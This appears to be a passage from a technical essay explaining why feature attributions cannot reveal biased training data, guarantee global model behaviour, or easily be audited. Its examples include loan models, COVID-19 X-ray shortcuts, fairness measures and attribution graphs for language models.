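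Reading a model can reveal a wrong goal if the reader can see the whole model. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that used a small decision tree to choose its moves and had to reach a goal without touching lava. It solved its training task every time. The researchers could see from the tree that the agent would fail if the goal or the lava moved, and it got stuck when they moved them. The tree contained the agent's rule for every position, whereas a local attribution would have covered only one move.

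## Why an attribution cannot show that the training data were unbiased

The reward in CoinRun was the right one, but the agent still learned the wrong goal because the coin was always at the far right in training. A well-chosen target is little use if the training data are faulty. Records about people can be faulty in four ways:

- Selective labels: outcomes exist only for the people whom earlier decisions let through.
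- Wrong labels: the recorded outcomes are less accurate for some groups than for others.
- Scarce or missing groups: the data hold few or no records of some kinds of people.
- Shortcuts: a feature predicts the label in the training data for a reason that won't hold in use, as the position of the coin did.

Each fault changes the function that the learning algorithm produces, so even a perfectly faithful attribution of that function reproduces the fault.

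### Selective labels

Suppose 1,000 people with short account histories applied to a bank for a loan. A loan officer checked them all by hand and approved 200, of whom 20, or 10 per cent, defaulted. The other 800 would have defaulted at a rate of 30 per cent, but nobody knows this because they never got a loan. If the bank had lent to everyone, 20 + 240 = 260 people would have defaulted, a true rate of 26 per cent.

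The model is trained on only the 200 recorded outcomes and predicts a 10 per cent chance of default for an applicant with a short history. Suppose the bank also lent to all 1,000 applicants with long histories, and 12 per cent of them defaulted. With all 2,000 applicants as the background, the attributions are as follows.

| | Short history | Long history | Average | Attribution of a short history |
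|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the recorded outcomes | 10% | 12% | 11% | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the true rates | 26% | 12% | 19% | +0.07 |

The −0.01 is correct for the bank's model, but a caseworker would wrongly conclude from it that a short history is a slightly good sign. Including the 800 refused applicants in the background makes no difference, because the averaging uses their features, not the outcomes they would have had.

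Nobody can work out the true default rate from the bank's records either. It would be 2 per cent if none of the other 800 applicants would have defaulted, and 82 per cent if all of them would have. If the officer had picked the 200 by lottery, 10 per cent would be a fair estimate for everyone. The model and the attribution would be the same then, so a reviewer can't use them to find out whether the officer chose carefully or at random.

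The prediction of 10 per cent is right for people who pass the manual check, and it does no harm as long as the bank keeps that check. But if the bank replaced the officer with the model and lent to anyone with a predicted risk below 15 per cent, it would approve all 1,000 people, expect 100 defaults and get 260. The pneumonia model had the same problem, since asthmatic patients were low-risk only because doctors sent them to intensive care.

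### Labels recorded wrongly for some groups

The hospital that predicted cost instead of need had accurate records, but they measured the wrong quantity. Even records of the right quantity can be less accurate for some people than for others.

Suppose a disease affects 20 per cent of people in both the north and the south of a city. Clinics in the north find every case, while clinics in the south miss half. The records then show rates of 20 and 10 per cent, and a model that uses the district as a feature predicts those rates. If the people in the background data are split evenly between the two districts, living in the south gets an attribution of −0.05. It would get the same attribution if the disease really were half as common there.

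Removing the district from the model doesn't solve this, because the model can use other features that are more common in the south, such as certain jobs. The negative attribution then goes to the job, where it is harder to recognise as the result of a recording error. Testing the model on records held back from training doesn't reveal the error either, because the clinics missed the same share of cases in those records too.

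### Scarce and missing groups

An attribution does not show how many training records a prediction is based on. If one of ten applicants defaulted in one dataset and 100 of 1,000 in another, a model that predicts the observed default rate returns 0.10 for both, and the attributions against the same background are identical. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from below 1 per cent to about 44 per cent with ten records, and from 8 to 12 per cent with 1,000.

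When a group is rare in the training data, a model may apply the majority's pattern to it. In an extreme case, a symptom raises the risk of a disease from 10 to 30 per cent in men but lowers it from 30 to 10 per cent in women. Half of each sex have the symptom, and men make up 99 per cent of the records. A model without sex as a feature predicts a risk of 29.8 per cent for people with the symptom and 10.2 per cent for people without it. A woman with the symptom therefore gets an attribution of +0.098 for it, although it lowers her risk. If the data contained no women at all, the attribution would be +0.10 and would still exactly equal the difference between her prediction and the average prediction.

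### Shortcuts that attributions exposed

Attributions have a better chance of revealing a shortcut than a missing outcome, because the model uses the shortcut, whereas a missing outcome leaves nothing in the model to find. Ordinary accuracy tests often miss shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that the test data often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, so accuracy stays high.

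Attribution's best-known success was revealing that a classifier recognised horses by a tag on the photograph. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to explain two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. LRP passes a prediction backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels. For one classifier, a neural network, the heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider. For the other, which used a technique called Fisher vectors, it highlighted a tag in the lower left corner that named the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed.

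The researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, which clearly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from car to horse.

The researchers missed a second shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. They found it only with software that grouped the heatmaps for a whole class by similarity. The neural network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding added to make their pictures square, which was usually plain blue like the sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

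Attributions also helped to expose shortcuts in medicine. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, assembled training data the way several published systems had. The X-rays without COVID-19 came from a collection of 112,120 at one American hospital, and the X-rays with it came from an existing collection of 408 taken from publications and websites. The models could therefore use any visible difference between the two collections to predict the disease. They did well on new images from the same collections, but their performance fell by half on X-rays from Spain.

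The attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image and the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by editing images. In one pair, they swapped the letters between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, which raised the log-odds of COVID-19 for the X-ray without the disease by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. Only about four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of another image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 collection, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

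DeGrave and colleagues regard explanations as a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. But they had good reason to suspect a shortcut before they looked at any map, because they knew how the data had been put together and the models had failed on the Spanish X-rays. The maps helped them work out which shortcuts the models used. The researchers also warn that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works in both places. For instance, neural networks could still predict a patient's sex from X-rays taken at new hospitals, so a COVID-19 model could use a difference in infection rates between men and women there too.

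### Planted shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help when nobody knows what to look for. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays graded for arthritis and photographs of ten dog breeds. In the training images, they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background that appeared with only one class. For example, the tag appeared only on hand X-rays of children before puberty.

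To check that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the signal to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as relying on the shortcut if it then put more than 85 per cent of these images in the signal's class. For a model to count as sound, that share had to stay below 10 per cent for each of the three signals.

They then scored how similar the attribution maps were in three comparisons. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high.

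- Detection compares the shortcut model's map, for an image with the signal, to an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
- Cause for concern compares the shortcut model's map with a sound model's, for images without the signal. A high score is bad, because nothing in the map would then alert a reviewer.
- False alarm compares the same two models for images with the signal. A high score is bad, because the sound model then appears to use the signal too.

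The table gives the scores for two of the four attribution methods on the hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass through the network.

| Comparison | Integrated Gradients, tag | Integrated Gradients, blur | Guided backpropagation, tag | Guided backpropagation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
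| Cause for concern | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they did not reveal the blur. They also often highlighted the tag for models that didn't use it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps' similarity to the ideal map for the tag was higher for sound models (0.76) than for models that relied on the tag (0.71).

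Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal that is absent from the images a reviewer looks at. Their scores support this conclusion less clearly than the researchers suggest. For every method except guided backpropagation, the cause-for-concern scores for the tag and the blur were between 0.22 and 0.42, so the maps of sound and shortcut models did differ. Still, the maps of two sound models might differ just as much, and a reviewer usually has no second model for comparison.

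The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how sensitive the prediction of a class is to a concept, such as "hospital tag". The user supplies example images of the concept. This method detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. It returned tagged training images when the test image was tagged, so a user had to know to choose a tagged test image.

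Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). The researchers told one group that the models might rely on spurious signals. These are the median ratings.

| Participants saw | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
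| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The attribution maps made participants somewhat more doubtful about the shortcut models, but not enough to reject them. Even participants who knew about possible shortcuts and saw the maps gave these models a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale. Only participants who knew about possible shortcuts and saw concept activation rejected the models.

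The horse tag and the X-ray letters were easier to find than a blur because they were distinct marks that anyone could recognise once a map highlighted them. Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared heatmaps across whole classes and found the padding that way. Both teams then edited the images to check what they had inferred from the maps. A caseworker with one attribution for one case has no other cases to compare and no tests on edited inputs, though the shortcut may still be easy to recognise.

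### Newer tests of the same question

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ask whether the heatmaps in the horse study highlighted the tag because the model had learned it or because it stood out. They trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a watermark, so it was a useful shortcut. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had a watermark, so it did not help to tell them apart. The third had no watermarks.

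The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut, and their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer correlated with dogs. But all five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a gradient version of SHAP, gave the watermarked area about twice the average attribution for every network. This measure was highest for networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in the measure, while the watermark's role in training, as a shortcut or just noise, explained only 2 or 3 per cent.

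A simple edge-detecting filter, which doesn't use a model, produced similar maps. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values, three of the methods mostly gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark. The formula for Integrated Gradients helps explain this for that method, because it multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, pixels with low values can get only small attributions.

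Clark and colleagues' conclusion that the attributions are largely independent of the model seems too strong. The networks trained without watermarks became less accurate when one appeared, as their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 or 0.85. The watermark therefore affected their output, and a faithful attribution should give it some weight. In the horse study, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider while the other classifier's highlighted the tag, so those maps also depended on the model.

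Even if the attributions are faithful, an auditor cannot tell from them why a watermark stands out on the map. The watermark may be a shortcut, or an unfamiliar object that disturbs the model. The model may also use it to correct the pixels underneath, just as the diabetes model used breakfast to correct the blood-sugar reading. Clark and colleagues note that removing such a correction would be unnecessary and could make the model worse. Their networks trained with uninformative watermarks did about equally well on all three versions of the data.

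Some newer tests are more favourable. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers planted coughs in recordings used to train a model to recognise emotions. The explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, and the researchers think this would have alerted a developer who didn't know about the problem. But the explanation for a model trained on the clean recordings also gave some weight to a cough, probably because that model had rarely encountered one. A developer who saw only that explanation might have wrongly suspected that the model had learned to use coughs as a shortcut.

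In *Learn to Rank* (2026), researchers added a small white circle to every training picture of sunglasses. The first attribution map highlighted ordinary features of the pictures, and the highlights moved towards the circle only as the researchers refined the map against the model trained on these pictures. They knew which map was right because they had planted the circle. A reviewer who saw only the first map would have had no reason to ask for another.

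Other researchers combine attributions with the training data. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction to specific regions of specific training images and report that this reveals shortcuts that conventional attributions miss. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses attribution maps to locate several shortcuts in image models, but it starts from sensitive attributes the auditor already knows.

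*UNMASK* (2026) tests text classifiers for shortcuts, and its first step does not rely on attributions. Suppose most film reviews that mention a certain director are positive. The first step checks whether the model calls negative reviews positive more often when they mention the director. If so, the name becomes a suspected shortcut, and the next step checks it on altered texts. The first step needs examples that go against the pattern. It would have been useless for the COVID-19 models, because every image from one collection was positive and every image from the other was negative.

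### A zero for sex or ethnicity

Reviewers may also look to attributions for evidence of discrimination, but a model can treat groups unequally even if sex or ethnicity gets an attribution of zero or isn't among the features at all. Cickovic and Serafino cite the Apple Card. In 2019, women appeared to get lower credit limits on it than men with similar profiles, even though sex was not an explicit input.

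A model can treat men and women differently without using sex because other features are correlated with it. Suppose a bank refuses everyone who works part-time and approves everyone else. Half of its applicants are women, and 60 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men work part-time. The bank therefore approves 40 per cent of women and 80 per cent of men. If we score a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, the average score is 0.40, and a refused applicant gets an attribution of 0.60 for part-time work and zero for sex.

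A second bank uses the same rule, but 40 per cent of both its male and its female applicants work part-time, and it approves 60 per cent of each group. The attributions are the same as at the first bank because each is calculated for one decision against the whole background, without comparing outcomes for men and women.

These figures use the marginal convention for filling in unknown features. The conditional convention would distinguish the two banks, because sex would get +0.10 for a refused woman and −0.10 for a refused man at the first bank, and zero for both at the second. But this calculation requires a record of each applicant's sex, and an auditor who has that record can find the gap of 40 percentage points just by comparing approval rates.

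A non-zero attribution doesn't prove unfair treatment either. Suppose an entrance test underrates women by 10 points. A model that adds 10 points to women's scores treats equally able people equally, even though sex has a non-zero attribution. If the model ignored sex, the attribution would be zero and women would still be underrated. Clark and colleagues make a similar point about predicting reoffending, where it may be desirable to include race or sex only to remove its influence on the prediction.

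Researchers who have surveyed this field are cautious about treating attributions as evidence of fairness. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) sort the literature's claims about these benefits into seven typical kinds. In a workshop version, *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of XAI* (2023), they describe explanation as "one of many tools" and ask researchers to specify which method helps whom with which aspect of fairness. For example, an attribution that shows a bank's model using a protected attribute may help an auditor check compliance with a ban on using it, but it doesn't help an auditor find out whether the bank wrongly refuses more women than men.

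Comparing outcomes has limits too. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a review of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that a model can meet every standard criterion for fair outputs while its reasoning is deeply unfair. This is a reason to examine how a model reaches its decisions as well as what it decides. But they also discuss the drawbacks of using after-the-fact explanations to certify that the reasoning is fair. Providers can also make a discriminatory model's attributions look harmless, so an auditor shouldn't rely only on attributions that a provider supplies.

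### Testing the data

Sampling records are a good place to start checking for bias, because they describe where the data came from, whom they cover and who is missing. Anyone who knew that the images with and without COVID-19 came from different collections could have predicted problems before training a model. DeGrave and colleagues call for researchers to report such details routinely. Their models also generalised poorly when both kinds of image came from the same region of Spain, so a similar origin isn't enough to rule out bias.

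Researchers can test a dataset for particular shortcuts directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a model can separate positive from negative images, that property is a possible shortcut. The researchers found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset compiled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Finding neither does not rule out shortcuts that the researchers didn't test for.

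*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that collecting more data of the same kind may not help. It describes software that checks large collections of X-rays before training and suggests which images a person should review.

Error rates by group can reveal that a model works badly for a scarce group if the test data include enough of its members. In the symptom example, a separate test on women would show that the model overrates the risk of those who have the symptom and underrates the risk of those who don't. But the test also depends on accurate labels. If the southern clinics miss half the cases, the model will look accurate in the south. The bank's model will also look accurate on approved applicants, since 10 per cent of those with short histories do default.

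To find wrong labels, somebody has to measure the outcome again more accurately. The city could draw 200 people at random from each district and give them all the same thorough examination. It should find about 40 cases in each sample, but the old records would show only about 20 of the southern cases.

Correcting for selective labels requires outcomes for people who would normally be refused. The bank could lend to 100 of these 800 people, chosen at random, and about 30 would default. It could then estimate the true default rate for all 1,000 people at roughly 19 to 34 per cent, which is enough to show that 10 per cent is far too low. The bank would have to accept about 30 defaults to learn this, and a court could hardly release defendants at random. Where cases are assigned to officials more or less at random, an auditor can instead compare lenient officials with strict ones, because the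 lenient officials approve some people whom the strict ones would have refused.

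## Why explained decisions do not add up to a guarantee about the whole model

Better records would improve the bank's model, but someone would still have to find out how it treats applicants whose cases nobody has reviewed. That requires a global claim, which is a statement about the model's behaviour over all inputs or a stated range of them. One example is "A missed payment never lowers the predicted risk." To support this claim with attributions, a reviewer has to generalise from the cases they have seen to those they haven't.

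### What one explanation rules out

One attribution does narrow down what the model might do on other inputs. Suppose a reviewer knows the loan background and that the model uses two yes-or-no features, but has never seen the formula. If the only prediction they know is the 0.50 for the applicant with both a missed payment and a short history, the predictions for the other three kinds of applicant could be anything between 0 and 1.

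The bank then sends the SHAP values, 0.25 for the missed payment and 0.095 for the short history. Each is a weighted sum of the four predictions, so the reviewer has two equations for three unknowns. If s is the prediction for somebody with only a short history, the solution is

$$f(\text{missed payment only}) = 0.01 + 1.6s, \qquad f(\text{neither mark}) = 0.26 - 1.4s.$$

Predictions can't be negative, so s is at most about 0.19. Every value from 0 to that limit gives a model with exactly the same attribution. The table shows three of these models, starting with the bank's own.

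| Model | Neither mark | Missed payment only | Short history only | Both marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.15 (the bank's) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| s = 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| s = 0 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.50 |

The reviewer has learned, among other things, that the predicted risk for anyone with neither mark is at most 0.26. But in the last model, a missed payment on its own lowers the predicted risk from 0.26 to 0.01, so the reviewer still can't tell whether the claim about missed payments is true.

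Adding features makes this much worse. With ten yes-or-no features, one explained prediction supplies 11 equations for 1,024 predictions, one for each kind of applicant. With twenty, it supplies 21 equations for more than a million.

### Informative explanations

Günther and colleagues, who gave a later version of their paper the title *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general definition. They start with a class of functions, 𝓕, that contains every model the reviewer considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. Learning the prediction for a case x₀ leaves only the functions that return it, and learning the explanation leaves only those that also have that explanation:

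$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\},$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0)\}.$$

Here E is the explanation method. In the loan example, the first set has three free predictions and the second has one.

An explanation might exclude only a few freakish functions, which would hardly help a reviewer. Günther and colleagues therefore compare how flexible the two sets are, using a measure called Rademacher complexity. Draw n random cases, toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and find the function in the set that matches the labels best. The complexity is the average quality of that match:

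$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right],$$

where σᵢ is the label of case i. For functions with values between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels has a complexity of 1. A set with a single function has a complexity of 0, because one fixed function agrees with coin tosses only by luck. An explanation is informative if the second set is strictly less complex than the first. In plain words, learning the explanation must reduce the freedom to make up predictions for other cases.

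An explanation that merely repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful to the model, but it rules out no possible behaviour on other inputs. By contrast, the gradient of a linear model, together with one prediction, determines the model's output for every input.

For complex models, by contrast, the gradient is never informative if the reviewer knows only that the model is differentiable and has outputs between −1 and 1. This is because one can take any such function that matches the coin tosses at the n random cases and bend it in a tiny neighbourhood of x₀ until it has the required gradient there, without changing its values at the other cases. The same construction works for functions that are almost linear but have very small, steep wiggles, because the gradient at a point may reflect only the wiggle.

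Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are not informative either if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, even though SHAP averages predictions over much of the data. The SHAP values for an explained case depend only on the model's average prediction and its predictions for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that case. A deep tree can put each of the n random cases in its own box, small enough to contain no inputs that share a feature value with the explained case, and match any label there. It can then adjust its predictions elsewhere to keep the average unchanged.

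The proof assumes that features vary continuously, so that two random people never share an exact value. Yes-or-no features break this assumption, so the result does not apply to the loan model, which has only four kinds of input. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative in a similar case, where functions are constant on the cells of a known grid. One continuous feature, such as income, is probably enough to repeat the argument, and most credit models have one.

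### What makes an explanation informative

Restricting the class of possible models can reverse these results. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth if n is large enough. A tree with K levels of splits has at most 2ᴷ leaves, and if all of them are needed to match the random labels, none are left to bring the tree's average prediction to the one that the SHAP values imply.

For gradients, there must be a limit on how fast the gradient changes as well as on how steep the function is. Suppose the predicted risk rises at a rate of 1 per unit of some feature, and a reviewer knows that this rate can change by at most 10 per unit of the feature. If the feature increases by 0.1, the prediction must then rise by between 0.05 and 0.15. Without the limit on how fast the rate changes, the reviewer can't put any useful limits on the change in the prediction.

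The provider can also supply the missing knowledge with the explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if it comes with a guarantee that explanations change only slowly within a stated radius. Gradient explanations with this guarantee are informative even if the reviewer otherwise knows only a limit on the model's steepness. But someone with access to the model has to establish the guarantee.

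Another method, anchors, comes from the inventors of LIME and produces a rule, such as "income below 20,000 and at least two late payments", along with the share of people covered by the rule who get the same decision as the applicant. If that share is exactly 100 per cent, the explanation is informative even for trees of unlimited depth. A share of 99 per cent is not enough, because a deep tree can contain any finite number of exceptions in the remaining 1 per cent. The negative results don't apply to a perfect anchor because it is a global claim about everyone the rule covers.

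The positive results are weaker than they may sound. "Informative" requires only some reduction in complexity, however small, and Günther and colleagues leave measuring that reduction to future work. They also point out that image classifiers can be accurate while their gradients change slowly, so a class that meets the condition can still contain very complicated models.

### True but uninformative

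An explanation that is uninformative in this sense can still state a true fact about one case. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, measured from its average. Günther and colleagues prove that even these exact explanations are uninformative if the functions can be trees of any depth. Knowing that income added 0.10 to this applicant's score doesn't limit what it adds for somebody with a slightly different income.

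Subtracting the sum of the SHAP values from the prediction also gives the model's average prediction over the background data. This average doesn't count as informative for deep trees, because a deep tree can match any finite set of labels and still have that average.

Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation is meant to concern only one decision. They answer that the algorithms probe the model at other inputs, so the explanation and the model's behaviour there must constrain each other, and that an explanation method can be judged only on several cases together. This is a good defence of the definition as a test for audits, but it doesn't justify their stronger conclusion that "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from uninformative explanations, because the applicant whose income added 0.10 has learned something true about their own score.

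Collecting more explanations doesn't necessarily help. Günther and colleagues write that if each explanation is uninformative, a set of them will be too. This doesn't follow from the definition alone, because two facts together can imply something that neither implies separately. For deep trees, however, the argument extends directly to sets of explanations, provided the small boxes avoid inputs that share a feature value with any of the explained cases.

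### Three hundred decisions without a fault

Statistics offers another way to argue from a few cases to many, and it requires no assumptions about the shape of the model. Suppose a reviewer draws 300 decisions at random, examines each with its attribution, and finds no fault. If a proportion p of all decisions were faulty, the probability of this result would be

$$(1-p)^{300}.$$

This probability falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.0099. The reviewer can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the fault rate is below about 1 per cent. If a bank makes a million decisions, nearly 10,000 of them could still be faulty.

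Even this claim depends on random sampling. If the bank chose the 300 cases, or the reviewer took those that came with a complaint, the calculation doesn't apply. A random sample can also leave small groups almost unexamined. A group that makes up 1 per cent of applicants will contribute about three of the 300 cases, and three faultless cases are compatible with a fault rate of up to 63 per cent in that group. To put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the group's fault rate, the reviewer would need about 300 faultless cases from that group.

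Conditions must also stay the same. The sample describes the model and the applicants when it was drawn, but the bank may later retrain the model or start lending in another country. Applicants may also change their behaviour. If one unusual combination of answers gets almost anyone approved, it might occur once in a million honest applications and then spread quickly after somebody posts it online.

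Finally, the 1 per cent limit assumes that the reviewer recognises every faulty decision they examine. If they notice only half, the limit rises to 2 per cent. If the fault lies in the target or the training data, they may notice none, and the sample then puts no limit on the fault rate. For example, a caseworker may accept a patient's low score because the patient rarely visits a doctor.

A reviewer who examined the 300 decisions without any explanations, but could spot the same faults, would reach the same 1 per cent limit. Explanations can still reduce the work if an auditor chooses which cases to query and knows the model's class. *XAudit* (2022) reports experiments in which every type of explanation tested significantly reduced the average number of queries, although the worst cases remained bad. The benefit depended on the explanation method and the class of models, and the paper left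 auditing with approximate or incorrect explanations as an open problem.

### Checking the explanations themselves

An outside auditor may not be able to trust the explanations a company supplies. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how many cases it takes to check them. Their auditor sees the company's decisions and explanations for a random set of cases, but has no access to the model.

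An auditor can treat an explanation as a region around a case and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions inside it. LIME, gradients and anchors roughly fit this description. SHAP doesn't, because it isn't clear which region or rule its values correspond to. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad, meaning that the rule disagrees with the model for more than a share γ of the people in its region.

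To check an explanation this way, the auditor needs decisions for other people in the same region. Whether the check works therefore depends mainly on the locality λ, the proportion of the population inside the smallest region. If every region holds one person in a million, an auditor with 300 cases will usually have no two in the same region. Every explanation could then be made up without contradicting any of the decisions.

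Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With too few, there is always some model and some set of explanations for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, this many cases are enough:

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_1^2},$$

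where ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors the auditor will tolerate in the threshold γ and in the final estimate.

The region an explanation covers can be extremely small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example where the data lie on three concentric spheres and the model separates the middle one from the other two. For any case on the outer sphere, a linear rule either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than a billionth of the population.

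This example is artificial, and the lower limit on the number of cases applies to the worst-case model and explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg go further than their results allow when they conclude that groups of users without model access can never guarantee trust in a model. Their upper limit shows that users could check explanations that each cover a large part of the population, and they accept that anchors can be auditable on tabular data with few features. They are more convincing about images, where an explanation of one picture would often hardly apply to any other. Even a successful audit would show only that the rules match the model, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient for trust. They recommend giving an independent auditor more access to the model, which would also let the auditor query it directly.

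### What averages hide

Analysts often summarise a model by averaging attributions over many cases. Suppose being self-employed adds 0.2 to the predicted risk for half of a bank's customers, and being employed subtracts 0.2 for the other half. The signed mean for employment status is zero, which makes the feature look irrelevant. The mean of absolute values is 0.2, which shows that the feature matters but not whose risk it raises.

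More generally, the signed mean is a poor summary because, if the analyst averages over the background cases, the features' signed means sum to zero for every possible model. By completeness, each case's attributions add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction, and these differences cancel across the background cases.

Absolute means avoid that cancellation, but they can hide a large effect on a few people. For example, a fraud flag might add 0.2 to the risk score of the 1% of customers who have it. In an additive model, the flag gets an attribution of 0.198 for those customers and −0.002 for everyone else, so its absolute mean is about 0.004. A feature that moves everybody's score up or down by 0.004 has the same absolute mean. An analyst who drops the lowest-ranked features might never look at the flag, even if it alone determines whether those customers get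 a loan.

Plotting every person's attribution would reveal the flag, and averaging the attributions by group would show who is affected, if the bank records the relevant groups. *Regional Explanations* proposes explanations that cover more than a single case but less than the whole model. All of these summaries describe only the cases used to produce them.

### Attribution graphs for language models

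Researchers who study language models face the same problem of generalising from single cases. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for tracing how a model arrives at its next word. The method shows much more of the model's internal workings than SHAP does, but it also explains one input at a time.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a second network to imitate part of the model's internal calculations with units that are easier to interpret. Many of these units respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph showing how the active units influence one another and the output. Apart from the effect of a threshold, each unit's activity is the sum of its incoming links, much as SHAP values add up to a prediction.

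In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million units. When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a more direct shortcut. To test the path through Texas, the researchers suppressed the Texas units in the model and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a graph alone, but it applies only to this prompt and very similar ones.

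Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their case studies "existence proofs" and a "biased sample", and say they can't guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. In one case study, the model chose a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it. They found units for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and don't know whether the model didn't plan in the others or their tools missed the planning.

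Part of the difficulty is that the graphs leave out some of the model's calculation. The method doesn't explain the model's attention, which controls what information moves between words. In one multiple-choice question, the model correctly chose answer B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the choice to a unit that marks text following the letter B, but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since added attention to the graphs. Other gaps appear as "error nodes", which stand for whatever the second network failed to reproduce. When the model refused a garbled request for malware, almost every node for the garbled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words. Such gaps are a problem for safety reviewers,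 who would care most about unusual requests.

It is also hard to combine graphs from different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and looked for a unit that was active in all of them, but found none. They say that a description would ideally be valid for every input, and that their graphs are valid only locally.

They came closest to that ideal with addition. There are only 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, so they could run every one and see exactly when each unit was active. This exposed mistakes in labels they had based on examples of text. For instance, they had labelled one unit as responding to sums ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They remark that such mistakes must be much more common for units related to refusals, where nobody can list all the cases.

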